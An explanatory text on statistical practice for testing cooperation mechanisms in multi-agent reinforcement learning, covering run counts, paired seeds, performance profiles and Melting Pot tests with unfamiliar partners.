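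Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five algorithms 100 times each on a set of 26 Atari games. Researchers usually do 3 to 10 runs, but comparing median scores reliably took closer to 50 or 100. In *CRAX* (2026), a set of tests for safe reinforcement learning, three runs per method were also too few to tell which method was best. On average, the uncertainty interval narrowed from about 90% with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five. Beyond five, extra runs helped less on most tasks.

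Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, reviewed 75 papers on cooperative learning agents and found that a third gave no proper estimate of this uncertainty. They also reanalysed an earlier comparison of algorithms on 14 maps from the video game StarCraft, in which one algorithm had clearly beaten another. The difference disappeared when they used only a selection of six maps. A designer who tests a mechanism on one Harvest map could be misled in the same way.

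Agarwal and colleagues point out that a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that a mechanism had no effect, and they recommend reporting a range of plausible effects. If the range runs from a loss of 2 apples per agent to a gain of 3, the mechanism probably did very little. If it runs from a loss of 30 to a gain of 40, the experiment was too imprecise to show whether the mechanism helped, hurt or did nothing.

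Matched controls can narrow this range without extra runs. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared a simulated economy with and without a basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both versions. When Sharma analysed the runs in matched pairs, basic income lowered the Gini coefficient for wealth by between 0.027 and 0.052. When Sharma analysed the same 44 runs as if they were unrelated, the range went from a fall of 0.097 to a rise of 0.018, so it was unclear whether inequality had fallen.

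Pairing runs by seed helps only if a seed that produces a high result in one version tends to do so in the other. Sharma suggests that each seed led the economy towards one of a few tax regimes, with or without a basic income. Harvest may be less predictable, because one different early move can change the rest of the run. Shuffled reputation scores are a better control than no scores, because both versions can then start with identical networks.

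### Averages that hide successes

A mechanism can appear to have no effect because it helps in some runs and hurts in others. Suppose agents in Harvest collect 50 apples each without a mechanism. With it, they collect 70 in half the runs and 30 in the other half, so the average is still 50. The designer should then look for what differed between the two groups of runs early in training, such as how many agents were tagging offenders.

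An experiment with only a few runs may miss all of a mechanism's successes. If a mechanism works in 30% of runs, there is a 34% chance that three runs will all fail, but less than a 3% chance that ten will all fail.

In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a method for training computer-using agents produced the desired click in 0 of 14 attempts in an early run, which looked like a clear limit of the method. Five new runs had success rates of 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%. A single successful run can be just as misleading. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), two agents clearly learned to cooperate in one run, but four other runs with the same settings and different seeds failed.

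Results can be just as inconsistent when a mechanism adapts during training. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports five runs of a coin-collecting game with a planner meant to make two agents cooperate. Cooperation varied considerably between runs, and some runs achieved very little.

The designer should therefore plot every run, as *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* does, and report how many met a standard chosen in advance, such as apples lasting the whole episode. The designer should still report the other outcome measures, because a group can save its apples by keeping half its members in time-out. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a performance profile, a curve showing the share of runs that exceeded each possible score. In the example with 30 and 70 apples, the curve would have two steps, which an average of 50 would hide.

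Sometimes a designer needs to test the same agents more, rather than train more of them. *Memory or a Clock?* separates the variation due to training from the variation due to maps and to chance during testing, and one of its summary results turned out to be mostly noise from the test episodes.

### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together may adapt to one another's habits without learning the general rule. The Melting Pot tests check for this by pairing trained agents with strangers. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* describes three kinds of test, in which the agents can't learn any further:

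| Test | Who takes part | What it could show about a mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | Mostly the trained agents, with a few strangers | Whether the group sanctions a greedy newcomer |
| Visitor | Mostly strangers, with a few of the trained agents | Whether an agent holds back among strangers that enforce the rule |
| Universalization | Copies of a single trained agent | Whether the commons survives if everyone behaves the same way |

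The visitor test can be particularly useful after a null result. If an agent overharvests in its own group but harvests less among unfamiliar agents that enforce restraint, it has learned to respond to enforcement, and its own group probably lacks it. If the agent overharvests in both groups, the result is harder to interpret, because an agent that never met an enforcer in training had no chance to learn how to react to one.

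In the first Melting Pot experiments, agents trained to increase the group's total reward also often did worse with unfamiliar agents than those trained to increase their own reward. A mechanism that shares rewards could therefore seem more effective in training than it would be in a mixed population. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) applies the resident and visitor tests to language-model agents.

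A high average score in such tests doesn't guarantee that agents can cooperate. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed a Melting Pot contest with 23 teams. The best entries were more likely to score well in situations that didn't require cooperation, and the winner reportedly used fixed rules written for particular games. To test a mechanism, the designer needs to include strangers that make compliance matter, such as agents that tag every offender, and should report the results with those strangers separately.
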